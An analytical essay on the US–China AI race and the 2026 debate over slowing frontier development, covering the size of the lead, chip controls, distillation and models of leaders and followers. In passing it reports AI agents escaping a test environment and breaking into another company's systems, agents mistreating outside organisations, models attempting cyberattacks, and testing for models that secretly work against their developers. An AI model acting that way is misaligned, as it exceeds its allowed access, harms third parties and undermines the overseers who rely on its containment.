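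Competition between American companies makes it hard to use an American lead for safety, because no company can easily stop alone. Merging them into one project would end that competition, but it would also put the country's most powerful technology under one chain of command. Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) argues tentatively against a merger, mainly for this reason. The same tradeoff appears in the ending of *AI 2027* in which OpenBrain slows down. The government centralises computing power and people keep control of superintelligence, but that control belongs to a small group of company managers and officials.

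Advocates of an American lead do not claim to have solved the problem of how to keep a government from abusing AI. Anthropic says that elected governments should be responsible for the technology, but does not explain what would stop them from abusing it. Aschenbrenner thinks anyone would struggle to resist using such power, and he hopes that Americans can rely on "the wisdom of the Framers". In *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), Amodei calls it "deeply unclear" whether existing political systems are mature enough to wield the power AI will bring.

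The best historical evidence for American restraint is that no president attacked the Soviet Union during the atomic monopoly. But restraint was also prudent at the time, and a country with a decisive strategic advantage would have less to fear. The belief that Washington would not abuse dominance therefore has only weak support, whereas the evidence that the Chinese government would abuse it is fairly strong.

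Someone can accept all this and still prefer an American winner, because one party already holds unchecked power in China, while in the United States that is only a risk. But that preference does not settle how long the American lead should be, which also depends on how American dominance compares with a rough balance in which neither country can dictate to the other. The case for a long lead therefore also depends on Amodei's claim that such a balance would not last, which is one of the least supported parts of the case.

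### Replies from China

The Chinese government objected to exclusive coalitions before Amodei proposed one. In October 2023 it published its Global AI Governance Initiative, which opposed closed groups and technological monopolies that hold back other countries' AI.

Chinese strategists have a more specific reason for concern. According to Katzke and Futerman, they emphasise "asymmetric strategic stability", in which China and its rivals remain vulnerable to each other even though their forces are unequal. An American AI system that could disarm China would end this stability even if the United States never used it. Amodei's hope for an eternal 1991 is also unlikely to reassure Beijing, because the Soviet Communist Party lost power that year.

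People in China's AI industry are more worried about chips. Anthropic reports that executives at leading Chinese laboratories fear falling further behind because they lack computing power. One said that a supply of restricted American chips would make a "huge, really huge" difference. Anthropic chose these remarks to support export controls. It dismisses Chinese officials and state media who call the controls futile, because it thinks they probably want to influence American policy. It also quotes a Chinese cybersecurity analyst who reacted to Mythos Preview by writing that China was still sharpening its swords while the other side had mounted a Gatling gun. Anthropic uses this remark to show how large the American advantage is, but the remark could equally support the critics, because a country that feels far behind has a reason to hurry.

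*Why is Anthropic's CEO so hostile towards DeepSeek and Chinese AI?*, a commentary on Amodei's January 2025 essay, accuses him of contradicting himself by playing down DeepSeek as a threat and then insisting that China must never match American models. The charge is not quite fair, because Amodei thought people exaggerated DeepSeek's threat to American companies, whereas he feared what China might do later with millions of chips.

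In ChinAI's *Anthropic's Dogma on US-China AI Competition*, Jeffrey Ding, an American political scientist who translates Chinese writing on AI, compares Anthropic's view of China to a religious dogma whose followers do not question their beliefs and are unwilling to consider contrary evidence. In earlier work with Allan Dafoe, Ding argued that a country can gain military power from a general technology by spreading it widely, even if another country developed it first. Anthropic accepts part of this argument. It writes that China could make up for weaker models by adopting AI faster, so a lead of 12 to 24 months might bring less dominance than either its supporters or its critics expect.

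Critics warn that talk of a US–China AI race could push China into racing. In July 2024, *Against Aschenbrenner* made a similar objection to *Situational Awareness*, which had appeared a month earlier. That November, a commission that advises Congress on China recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to build AGI first. Anybody in Beijing who wanted a Chinese crash programme could cite the recommendation. But the United States has not consistently acted on the argument for racing. The government later allowed Nvidia to sell H200 chips to China under certain conditions, which Rendall and colleagues take as a sign that the country has not fully committed to a race.

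## How close China has come since DeepSeek, and what it is racing for

How pressing either danger is today depends on how close China has come. On 20 January 2025 DeepSeek released R1, and many Americans learned that China was closer than they had thought.

### What R1 changed

R1 was a reasoning model, like OpenAI's o1. DeepSeek published its weights, the numbers a model learns in training, so anyone with enough chips could download and run R1. R1 scored 139 on Epoch AI's index. OpenAI's o1-mini had scored 137 in September 2024 and o1 had scored 143 in December, so R1 was one to four months behind.

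R1 had also taken surprisingly little compute. Epoch AI estimates that DeepSeek trained it with about 4 × 10²⁴ calculations, a fifth of what OpenAI had used for GPT-4 two years before. Grok 3, which xAI announced a month after R1, took nearly ninety times R1's compute and scored slightly lower, but it is an extreme comparison. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released at about the same time as Grok 3, took eight times as much as R1 and scored two points higher. The estimates also leave out the experiments that each company ran before the final training, so developing R1 took more compute than its estimate shows.

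Altman's promise to bring some releases forward is still the clearest sign that R1 made an American laboratory hurry. Others seem to have reacted less. Six months later, The Washington Times (2025) reported that DeepSeek had surprised many national security officials and researchers, but that many technologists in the industry had apparently become complacent again.

The case that R1 led the United States to drop a safeguard is weaker. Trump had promised to revoke Biden's order long before R1 came out. OpenAI also had close American rivals when it shortened some tests and loosened its safety policy that spring, so we cannot tell from the timing which competitor influenced those decisions.

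China did not steadily catch up after R1 either. By December 2025, no Chinese model had passed the score of OpenAI's o3, which was then eight months old.

### Eight months or six weeks

The most careful official estimate of the gap comes from CAISI (2026), the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation. CAISI estimates each model's ability and each question's difficulty together, based on which questions each model gets right. In April 2026 it tested DeepSeek's V4 Pro, the strongest Chinese model it had evaluated, and found it about as capable as OpenAI's GPT-5 from August 2025. On CAISI's scale, if V4 had an even chance of solving a task, OpenAI's newest model, GPT-5.5, would solve it about 93% of the time.

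V4 looked better on the tests DeepSeek chose to publish, matching American models that were only two months old. But DeepSeek's own technical paper put the lag at three to six months, according to the Council on Foreign Relations commentary *DeepSeek V4 Signals a New Phase in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry*.

The choice of tests explains much of the disagreement. On a mathematics competition, V4 scored 97% and GPT-5.5 scored 100%. The gap was much wider on a programming test that CAISI keeps private, where V4 scored 44% and GPT-5.5 scored 78%, and on hacking problems, where they scored 32% and 71%. CAISI works for a government that wants American companies to be ahead, but it committed to its tests before seeing the results. Developers also cannot easily train a model for a test they have never seen.

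In July 2026 the Beijing company Moonshot AI announced Kimi K3, and Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) said that America's commanding lead was gone. K3 beat the best public models from Anthropic and OpenAI at building web pages, and came third behind those two models on the index of Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models. scaling01 calculated K3's lag on this index and on Epoch AI's, measuring from the American models that scored just above and just below it.

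| Measured by | Chinese models | Months behind |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Best available, 2023–2025 | 7 on average (4–14) |
| CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro, April 2026 | About 8 |
| scaling01, on Epoch AI's index | Kimi K3, July 2026 | 4.4–5.3 |
| scaling01, on Artificial Analysis's index | Kimi K3, July 2026 | 1.2–1.6 |

The last two rows describe the same model on almost the same day. Short programming problems and tasks for AI agents make up 58% of the Artificial Analysis index, and K3 is very good at programming. Epoch AI's index gives more weight to harder tests, though K3's score there is scaling01's estimate from early results. K3 was still behind a seven-month-old American model in difficult mathematics.

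The gap in hacking was large too. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint test by CAISI and Britain's AI Security Institute, tested models on a 32-step attack against a simulated company network. K3 got to step 17 on average, and the best American models got past step 28. The testers also gave the models 41 known flaws in the part of Chrome that runs web pages' code. The best American models turned about 20 of them into attacks that could run any code the attacker chose, while K3 managed none.

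Later reports differ. In October, China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) cited a Bloomberg Intelligence estimate that the gap had fallen from 15% early in the year to 9% in May and 3% after DeepSeek released V4.1 Flash in September. China Daily is a state newspaper, but it also quoted a former head of a Chinese government research institute who, much like CAISI, saw weaknesses in demanding reasoning and tool use. In late November, Ahmed (2026) reported in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* that the lag could grow to as much as nine months. Both could be right, since scores on popular tests bunch near the maximum even when the leader is still pulling away on harder work.

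The gap may shrink in months without shrinking in capability, because the same difference in capability takes less time to cover when the best models improve faster. Epoch AI found that since January 2026 the best open models, whose weights are public, had been four months behind the best closed ones, or 8 points on its index. This roughly compares the two countries, because nearly all leading Chinese models are open and the leading American ones are closed. At the earlier pace of 14 points a year, 8 points would be a gap of seven months. A gap of only four months implies that the best models were improving by about 24 points a year.

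All these figures measure how long ago American models reached the level that Chinese models have now. A laboratory considering a six-month repair needs to know how long its rival will take to reach the leader's present level. scaling01 estimated this for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview of April 2026. If Moonshot's models kept improving at the same rate, they would match it in late December, between eight and nine months later. The trend for Chinese models as a whole gave eleven months. So a laboratory that pauses may have about twice the five-month lead that K3's score suggests. The lead could be longer still if Chinese developers depend on learning from new American models.

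### Copying and holding back

Some of China's progress comes from distillation, for which a developer may send an American model hundreds of thousands or even millions of questions. CFR's *The Latest in U.S.-China AI Competition* notes that American laboratories distill their own models to make smaller versions, but their terms of service forbid competitors from doing so. All three leading laboratories and the White House accuse Chinese companies of doing it on a massive scale. K3 often says it is Anthropic's Claude when users ask, which suggests distillation, but a model might also pick up the habit from Claude's answers posted online.

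Chinese scholars see the accusation differently. Fudan University's *America's “Adversarial Distillation” Crackdown and the Politics of Global AI Innovation* (2026) calls distillation a widely accepted technique that Americans have recast as theft and a threat to national security. It describes the measures that followed in spring 2026, including a White House memorandum, bills in both houses of Congress, and a joint effort by OpenAI, Anthropic and Google to stop distillation.

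Nobody outside the companies knows how much distillation helps. Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* argues that it only partly explains China's progress, because Chinese laboratories also publish real innovations that American AI leaders recognise. scaling01 notes that Chinese models have improved faster than American ones on the Artificial Analysis index since the autumn of 2025, despite having less compute, and suspects distillation. But it is also easier to improve quickly when a competitor has already shown what works. If the crackdown on distillation succeeds, Chinese models' progress over the next year should be better evidence of how much it helped than any of these arguments.

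To the extent that China has relied on distillation, the measured gap understates how far behind it would be on its own. Unreleased models also make the American lead look smaller than it is. Anthropic's employees were using some version of Mythos Preview by 24 February 2026. The public had nothing comparable until Fable 5 in June, three and a half months later, so comparisons of public models in between would have missed most of that advantage. Chinese companies may hold models back too, but probably for less time, since scaling01 thinks American laboratories test theirs much more thoroughly. A leader that delays releases to test its models therefore looks closer to its rival than it is, which could make politicians less willing to accept the delays.

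Theft could have the opposite effect. If Chinese spies copied the weights of an unreleased American model, China would immediately have the same model as the leader, even though public tests would still show it months behind. But China would need enough chips to run the model, and many more to build on it.

### Chips for sale

China has far fewer of those chips. Segal's *The AI Balance of Power* put the American share of the world's AI computing performance at about 75% in May 2025 and China's at 15%, close to RAND's figures. The gap between individual companies can be larger. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) reports that Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on compute in 2025 as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu combined. Even Moonshot, which has a model near the frontier, ran so short of compute in July 2026 that it stopped accepting new subscribers, according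 to Observatorio Global UDLAP's *US-Chinese AI model*.

The Trump administration has loosened its restrictions on chip sales to China despite its fear of losing the race. In April 2025 it stopped sales of the H20, a chip that Nvidia had designed to stay within American export limits. Three months later it let them resume, as Becher describes in *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China*. It later allowed sales of the more powerful H200.

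By then the Chinese government had become the main obstacle. It limited imports of the H200 to protect China's own chip industry. *US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals* (Quaggin, 2026) reports that Jeffrey Kessler, who runs export controls at the Commerce Department, told Congress on 14 July 2026 that very few of the chips had reached mainland China and Hong Kong. ByteDance and Tencent received their first deliveries in August, under import licences that Beijing grants case by case. James (2026), in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*, understands that each company has American permission to buy up to 100,000 of the chips but must keep most of them outside the mainland.

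Kessler, meanwhile, pushed his staff to approve exports, sometimes over the objections of other agencies, according to a report cited by Stanciuc (2026) in *Nvidia H200 sales to China were fast-tracked by a top US official*.

An American official was hurrying to sell chips to China, the country's only close rival, while China was turning many of them away. Neither government was acting as if it expected the race to be decided within a year or two, and each may have been planning for a longer one. Nvidia argues that America wins when the world depends on American technology, and China would be safer from future export controls if it could make its own chips.

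### What China wants

Beijing's reluctance to import the best chips it can get fits the view that it is not mainly trying to build AGI. Brookings describes Chinese developers as racing to make models efficient, get them used worldwide, and put them into cars, phones and robots. China's "AI Plus" programme promotes AI in factories, hospitals, schools and laboratories, and the government's latest five-year plan makes robots and other machines with AI a target industry.

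The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *Two Loops* (2026) similarly describes the leading American laboratories as betting on compute and frontier models, and China as organising around open models and rapid use across the economy. The same commission asked Congress in 2024 for a Manhattan Project to build AGI first.

In *Winning the AI Race is More Complicated Than You Think*, Kahl, a senior Pentagon official under Biden, and Mitre divide the competition into five races. Four are to build the most capable models, supply the rest of the world with AI technology, use AI in the economy, and use it in the armed forces and intelligence agencies. The fifth is a race to the bottom on safety, which both countries should want to avoid. Kahl and Mitre think the United States may be narrowly ahead in building models but is in a weaker position in the other races. American officials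 sometimes define victory as something other than AGI. Kahl and Mitre quote Sacks as saying that America will have won if 80% of the world uses its technology.

It is less clear that China is ahead in adopting AI. CSIS's *Hedged Bets on the U.S.-China AI Race* compares three surveys. A July 2024 survey found that 83% of Chinese organisations used generative AI, against 65% of American ones, while a March 2025 survey found the two regions level. In November 2025, Microsoft estimated that 26% of working-age Americans used AI, compared with 15% of working-age Chinese, although China still had more users in total. China has a much clearer lead in factory robots, with about two million in operation in 2024 against fewer than 400,000 in the United States.

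Some Chinese companies do talk about AGI, however. Brookings names two exceptions to its own account, DeepSeek's founder Liang Wenfeng and Alibaba's chief executive Eddie Wu. They matter because they run two of the Chinese companies nearest the frontier, and one company would be enough to build a dangerous system. Moonshot's behaviour is also hard to reconcile with a modest goal. Its K3 model has 2.8 trillion parameters, which made it the largest open model and nearly twice the size of DeepSeek's V4. K3 was also among the best models at writing the low-level code that makes AI chips run faster, a skill that helps researchers build the next model.

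The emphasis on efficiency is also weak evidence of what Chinese developers want. A company that cannot get a hundred thousand advanced chips has to make do with fewer, whatever it hopes to build, and Brookings accepts that necessity drives part of China's approach. The executives who told Anthropic how much they wanted American chips did not sound content to stay behind. The government's import limits are better evidence, because Beijing could have had more compute and refused it. Probably a few Chinese companies are trying to build AGI while the government mainly wants productive factories and independence from American suppliers.

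### A close rival with other aims

If that is right, the Chinese government may not much mind losing the race to AGI, which makes a close follower less dangerous in the model by Armstrong and colleagues. When the leader is seven months ahead and complete safety would delay it by two years, it chooses a safety level of only 0.36 if the follower thinks losing is 80% as bad as a disaster. If the follower thinks losing is only 30% as bad, the leader chooses 0.97.

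But the leader must know this about its rival, and Americans have mostly assumed the worst. The day after Moonshot announced K3, Axios' *Kimi K3's performance bolsters Sacks' case against AI regulation* (2026) described Sacks using the model to argue that innovation should not require permission. Chief executives were saying they could not slow down for fear that China would catch up. Two months later, though, Amodei, Altman and Musk all backed a slowdown, so China's closeness had not stopped them from wanting one, or at least from saying they did.

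China's interest in adoption puts American companies under a pressure they did not face in 2023. By July 2026 Chinese models held the top five places by weekly use on OpenRouter, a marketplace where developers choose among hundreds of models, according to Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026). K3 cost 40% less than an Anthropic model that it outranked. If American companies cut corners when a competitor threatens their sales, a Chinese company can now lead them to do so even if it has no interest in AGI.

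Giving models away is also a good way to win users, and it spreads the models' capabilities. K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting cyberattacks in the British and American tests. In one of ten attempts, it completed the whole attack on the simulated network, which had no active defenders. A developer that has published a model's weights cannot withdraw them or repair the safeguards on other people's copies. So the American lead is also roughly how long defenders have to fix their software before anyone can download a model with dangerous capabilities.

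China's aims could also change quickly. If Beijing decided next year that AGI would settle the balance of power, a two-year lead would give the United States some time to notice and respond. But Chinese companies only a few months behind would already have the researchers and most of the methods, and the government could order them to pool their chips.

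## The 2026 proposals to slow down, and whether the American lead can pay for it

In the summer of 2026, when Chinese models were somewhere between a few weeks and eight months behind American ones, people at the leading American laboratories began asking for ways to slow down. Until then, the claim that a close rival prevents restraint had rested mostly on theory and on what executives said they feared. Now companies and governments had specific proposals to accept or refuse.

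### From June to September

On 4 June Anthropic published a report on recursive self-improvement. AI models were writing 80% of the company's code, and the length of the tasks they could reliably finish alone was doubling about every four months. Anthropic thought a slowdown would probably be good, but only if several laboratories in several countries stopped under the same conditions and could check on one another. Goldstein, in *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI*, points out that this analysis never mentions China, whose refusal alone would defeat the plan.

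Later that month the Commerce Department, citing national security, ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals from its two newest models. Anthropic suspended both models entirely for about three weeks. Officials then made OpenAI delay the full release of GPT-5.6 (Nolan, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, 2026). So the government was willing to hold back leading American companies for a few weeks even though it feared losing the race. The order to Anthropic, however, restricted the use of finished models, not research on new ones.

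In July OpenAI disclosed that AI agents it was testing had escaped from their test environment and broken into the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face.

About a week later, employees of the leading laboratories published an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which 1,386 people had signed by September, including Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. The letter says that every company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone. It asks the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for pacing, which means developing AI more slowly than possible so that safety work can keep up. It does not ask anyone to slow down yet. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of the signatories, told Fortune that they wanted the option to pause rather than a pause itself.

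Some signatories of *Pacing the Frontier* added personal comments. Micah Carroll, who works on misalignment at OpenAI, worried that "margins for error will become increasingly small under international competitive pressures".

On 8 September, Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon resigned and wrote that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly. In *What the Past Tumultuous Week in AI Safety is All About*, Mok (2026) treats Coxon's post as the start of the public argument. Three days later, news came out that Altman had told OpenAI's staff he was open to slowing down alongside other laboratories (Slashdot, *Altman Considers Slowing Down AI Development*, 2026). Amodei published his own proposal the next day.

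### A slowdown no longer than the lead

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) gave two reasons for changing his mind. The first was that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors. The second was his fear that, within 6 to 12 months, more capable agents that behaved as badly as those in the Hugging Face incident could take over the entire internet.

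Amodei also said he had not supported a pause in 2023 because the models of that time were too weak to deceive anyone or act coherently in the world, so researchers could have learned little from them about controlling stronger ones. Today's models misbehave in ways that researchers can study. He thinks spending an extra year or two on that work, before AI reaches critical levels of capability, could greatly reduce the risk.

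His plan has three steps. First, each frontier company would let outside evaluators work inside it with employee-like access, which Anthropic immediately committed to do. Next, companies in democratic countries would agree on common safety standards and limits on the speed of progress, with governments helping where the law makes it hard for competitors to coordinate. Finally, democratic governments would try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, limited to what they could verify.

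Amodei wrote that the second step, a slowdown among democracies, is "limited by the lead" that their companies have over authoritarian countries, chiefly China. If the companies slowed by more than that, he argued, Chinese projects would pull ahead, take the risks that American companies were trying to avoid, and perhaps become able to dominate democracies militarily.

The American lead allows only a short delay. Suppose the lead is eight months and Chinese laboratories keep advancing as fast as American ones do at full speed. American laboratories could then stop completely for eight months, or work at two-thirds speed for two years, before China caught up. Either way, the delay would be eight months, which is shorter than the extra year or two Amodei hopes for. To get that much time, the United States would need a longer lead, or China would have to slow down too.

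Amodei wants the United States to keep its lead and also seek agreements with Beijing. According to *‘All Together Now’ in AI* (Parekh, 2026), he asked the government to keep the lead as large as possible by denying China advanced chips and chip-making equipment and by cracking down on smuggling, distillation and theft. He also ranked four possible agreements. He thought a ban on using AI to make biological weapons was feasible, and that joint testing before release would be hard to enforce. He considered a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, modelled on the SALT agreements, to be just on the edge of possible, and a full pause unlikely any time soon.

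The SALT comparison counts against the plan, because the Soviet Union rejected a freeze in 1964, when it was far behind, and accepted one when it was roughly level. Amodei would ask China to accept a speed limit while the United States tried to extend its lead. The early signs were poor. According to the headline of TechRadar's *Why are US AI giants calling for ‘Pacing The Frontier’*, China called the proposals a "Cold War tactic".

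American critics made related complaints. Shultz (2026), in *Dario Amodei Anoints Himself U.S. Secretary of State and Ambassador to China*, wrote that Amodei was inflaming relations with the country whose cooperation on safety America needs most, and that he had no evidence that people in China were unconcerned about losing control of AI. Anthropic's figures on how few Chinese laboratories publish safety evaluations are some evidence of this, but they don't show what the laboratories' researchers worry about. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, warned that an overwhelming American lead could make Beijing think it was running out of time to act, the danger that Katzke and Futerman describe.

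Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, objected to Anthropic's advocating a slowdown because the company was winning the commercial race and preparing to sell shares to the public, and a slowdown might preserve its position. That is a good reason not to let Anthropic write the rules, but it doesn't explain why companies behind Anthropic supported the idea.

### What the companies did next

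Altman promised the same day to give independent evaluators "employee-like access". Musk wrote, "Dario is right". Demis Hassabis, co-founder of Google DeepMind, thought the direction was correct but the details needed work. None of the replies quoted in The Business Times' *Anthropic CEO urges slower AI development as Altman, Musk rally behind call* (2026) mentioned China. Jensen Huang of Nvidia had spoken out against slowing down two days earlier.

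Altman went further than Amodei on one point. Amodei wanted an antitrust exemption so that companies could coordinate a slowdown without legal risk. *Sam Altman* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Altman said OpenAI did not need to wait for an exemption or for Congress, and that it now wrote a "safety case" before any training run likely to increase capability significantly. A safety case is a written argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for the next step. On 23 September, Altman told the UN Security Council that no level of catastrophic risk was acceptable and called for global standards (Stanciuc, 2026, *Sam Altman tells UN Security Council OpenAI will slow down*). China has a permanent seat on the council, and global standards would have to include it.

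By late October, failed training runs, forced pauses and a cancelled release had delayed OpenAI by weeks to months, according to *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (Parrack, 2026). OpenAI had also notified more than 100 organisations that its agents had behaved badly towards them. It stopped because things had gone wrong, so the delays are weak evidence that it had chosen a slower pace. But they show that a company with a close Chinese rival, and even closer American ones, will sometimes stop when its own systems alarm it.

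OpenAI gave outside evaluators less access than Altman had pledged. On 16 November it signed agreements with four outside groups. One of them, Apollo Research, will have six people working inside the company for four months to test whether OpenAI's models could secretly work against their developers. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information from its reports, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can publish what employees say only if OpenAI confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. OpenAI presented the agreements as meeting its commitments under the White House accord and did not mention Altman's pledge. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz welcomed the agreements but judged that they fell short of the pledge. MPR News' *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026)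 likewise called the programme much more restrictive than the access Altman had offered.

Evaluators and safety cases can delay a training run that looks dangerous, but neither sets a limit on how fast a company improves its models.

### Paying with compute

Amodei treats the American lead as a reserve that a slowdown gradually uses up. Parrack, writing for Forethought, treats the American advantage more as something that keeps renewing itself. By Parrack's estimate, the United States is only a few months ahead in research but has about nine times as much compute as China, and China would need years to close the compute gap. Parrack defines pacing as running frontier research below its top speed, for example by capping the compute that goes into it, while continuing to put AI to use.

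The gap between individual companies is smaller than nine to one. Parrack puts a leading American laboratory's compute at about 3.5 times that of a Chinese counterpart, and estimates that the American laboratory does research about 1.9 times as fast when both have equally capable AI. The difference in speed is smaller than the difference in compute because each additional chip helps less, partly because some experiments cannot start until others have finished.

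The two figures imply that research speed grows roughly with the square root of compute, since the square root of 3.5 is 1.87. (The exact exponent is log 1.9 ÷ log 3.5, or 0.51.) A laboratory would therefore need four times the compute to double its speed, and it could give up a good deal of compute without losing much speed. If the Chinese laboratory used all its compute for research, the American one would have these choices:

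| Research compute (Chinese laboratory = 1) | Research speed (Chinese laboratory = 1) | Compute left for safety and other uses |
|---|---|---|
| 3.5 | 1.9 | None |
| 2 | 1.4 | 43% |
| 1 | 1.0 | 71% |

Parrack suggests something like the middle row, in which the American lead keeps growing while the laboratory spends the rest of its compute on safety and security. In the bottom row, the lead stays the same, and the American laboratory takes nearly 23 months to make the progress it would have made in 12 at full speed. The almost eleven extra months for each year's worth of progress are close to what Amodei hoped for.

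But if American laboratories do research almost twice as fast as Chinese ones, their lead should have been growing by most of a month every month. Epoch AI found no such growth between 2023 and 2025, when the gap averaged seven months. The advantage may be new, because AI may only recently have become useful enough to speed up research. Or the estimate of 1.9 may be too high, in which case a slowdown would use up more of the lead than Parrack thinks. Or Chinese laboratories may be keeping up by copying American work. In that case, nearly half of their progress comes from that work, and they would slow down when the Americans did.

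Parrack also argues that pacing might not slow a company down at all, because a steadier company would avoid the accidents that delayed OpenAI. One company's problems over a single autumn are weak evidence for this. Amodei says similar but less severe incidents have happened across the industry, including at Anthropic, which presents itself as more careful than its rivals.

Parrack's main example of pacing is a cap on research compute, but Amodei thinks companies could game limits on training compute more easily than the checkpoints he prefers. At a checkpoint, a model that has gained some dangerous ability, such as breaking out of common test environments, would need certified safety properties before its release. Checkpoints may be easier to enforce, but nobody can say in advance how many months of delay they would cause, so it is harder to tell whether the American lead is long enough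 to absorb them.

### If the advantage is smaller than it looks

Opponents of a slowdown can reply that American companies would certainly lose time, while the advantages that are supposed to make up for it might not last. The lead in models might be eight months or six weeks, depending on the test, so the companies could use it up without noticing. The lead in compute depends on export controls that smugglers evade and that the administration has already loosened. If China can steal a finished model, it can gain overnight what the Americans spent a year on. Anthropic itself wrote in June that whoever continued while others paused "could inherit the lead".

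Leavy (2026), in *Anthropic's AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*, adds that the United States is already losing one part of the race. People downloaded Alibaba's open model Qwen three billion times in six months. Amodei's plan requires that someone be able to withdraw a model if it proves dangerous, and nobody can withdraw an open model, so Leavy expects the plan to stop American companies from competing for those users. This is a fair objection to that requirement, but a weaker one to slower research, because the leading American companies had kept their best models closed long before anyone proposed pacing.

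Parrack considers three ways the compute argument could fail. In the first, China pools its compute in a single project and the United States cannot. Parrack calculates that if China put half of its compute into research, each American frontier company could match it with a small fraction of its own, and the United States would have about 17 times as much compute as China left for other uses. That ratio follows if China has 1 unit of compute, the United States has 9, and each spends 0.5 on research, leaving 0.5 and 8.5. But this counts only one American company's spending. If four companies each matched China, they would spend 2 units, and the ratio would fall to 14. The fraction may not be small either. If those four companies shared two-thirds of American compute equally, each would need a third of its own to match China. Pooling would help China, but on these figures it would not make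 China faster than any of the American companies.

The second possibility, that export controls fail, is more serious. The 2025 essay *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* cites a projection that allowing large chip sales would cut the American advantage in newly added compute from 10–30 times to about 2 times. If the overall advantage fell from 9 times to 2 times, and the gap between individual companies shrank in proportion, the American laboratory in Parrack's example would have about 0.8 times the compute of its Chinese counterpart and would do research more slowly even without pacing. So far, Beijing's own import limits have helped to prevent large sales. A slowdown would leave the United States less time to recover if the controls failed, though it would not by itself make them fail.

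In the third case, the United States misjudges its pace and China pulls ahead. By Parrack's figures, the United States would still have some protection, because even with equally good models it could run about nine times as many AI workers, enough to set several defenders against each Chinese attacker. It could also put the compute it had saved back into research. But the estimate that American research is 1.9 times as fast assumes that both countries have equally capable AI. If AI is doing much of the research, a country that gets ahead also has the better researchers, and extra compute might not be enough to catch it. The protection is therefore weakest under rapid recursive self-improvement, and the prospect of such self-improvement is the main reason for wanting to slow down.

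Espionage is as much an argument against racing as against pacing. If Chinese spies can copy American models, racing gives them a more capable and less tested model to steal. Parrack argues that laboratories are not on track to withstand espionage by a determined government, and that pacing would give them time to improve their security. The extra time helps only if the laboratories use it for that purpose.

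### Cheap rules and expensive pauses

Most safety rules cost far less than a slowdown. Alexander's 2025 estimate of 1–2% starts with tests of whether a model can hack infrastructure or help make biological weapons. He put their cost at about $25 million per company, at most a tenth of a percent of the $25 billion or more needed to train a model like GPT-6. People who worked in laboratories told him that staff, complexity and delay would raise the figure to about 1%. He thought later demands, such as outside audits and chips that report their location, might add another 1%.

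Alexander equates a tenfold compute advantage with a lead of one to two years. By that conversion, losing 2% of its compute would set the United States back three to six days. Some of the rules might even lengthen its lead. California requires companies to report how they protect unreleased models from theft, and chips that report their location would be harder to smuggle.

By the same conversion, halving the compute used for research would shorten the American lead by four to seven months, which is most or all of it on many estimates. So Alexander's figures are a strong argument against citing China to reject tests and audits, but they don't show that America could stay ahead through the kind of slowdown Amodei wants. That would require Parrack's claim about research speed to be roughly right.

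### What China was a reason to refuse

Americans took the less demanding steps without waiting for China. Anthropic invited evaluators in, OpenAI began writing safety cases and later admitted four outside groups, and the Commerce Department held back two of the most capable models. Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman Voices Support for 'Pacing' AI Development* (2026) reports that Altman expected the shift towards safety to have drawbacks and thought it worthwhile anyway. All this happened in a year when China was within months of the frontier, so a close rival does not make all restraint impossible.

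The refusals concerned larger steps. Trump cited China when he rejected a slowdown the day after Amodei's essay appeared, though he also dismissed the warnings behind it. Even Amodei, who was asking for restraint, cited China in ruling out any slowdown longer than the American lead.

A middle option is for American companies to slow down together for several months. Amodei's rule allows this, so China's progress does not yet rule it out. The companies would have to trust one another, and might need antitrust officials to let them coordinate. Amodei wanted regulation covering every American frontier laboratory, so that no company would be at a disadvantage for being careful. Competition with China could still prevent such a law indirectly, because Trump's wish to stay ahead makes him less likely to support it, even if the companies it would slow down are asking for it.

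## Models and experiments of 2026 on leaders and followers

Amodei would let American companies slow down by no more than their lead over China, so a slowdown would have to end when China catches up. During 2026 several researchers worked out what a leader and a follower would do if each chose its own speed. In one of their models, both developers begin to hold back when the follower catches up.

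### Waiting for the follower to catch up

Twelve days after Amodei's essay, the economists Drew Fudenberg and Andrew Koh published *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, a paper on when two profit-seeking companies would slow down without a government making them. In their model, each company can change its speed at any moment, from a complete stop to full speed. Knowledge of how to keep AI safe improves at a steady rate, g, which is slower than full speed. Nothing can go wrong while the more advanced company's AI stays within what this knowledge can handle. Above that level, a disaster can happen at any time and would end both companies' profits for good. Even if the companies then stop, the danger lasts until safety knowledge catches up.

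No company ever wins this race. Until there is a disaster, each one earns profits that rise with its own capability and fall with its rival's.

Fudenberg and Koh compare two strategies, racing and pacing. Under racing, both companies always go at full speed. Under pacing, the company that is behind goes at full speed until it draws level, while the leader picks the best time to stop and wait. They then advance together, only as fast as safety knowledge does. If they are already above the safe level when they draw level, they stop until safety knowledge catches up, unless the wait would be so long that they would rather race.

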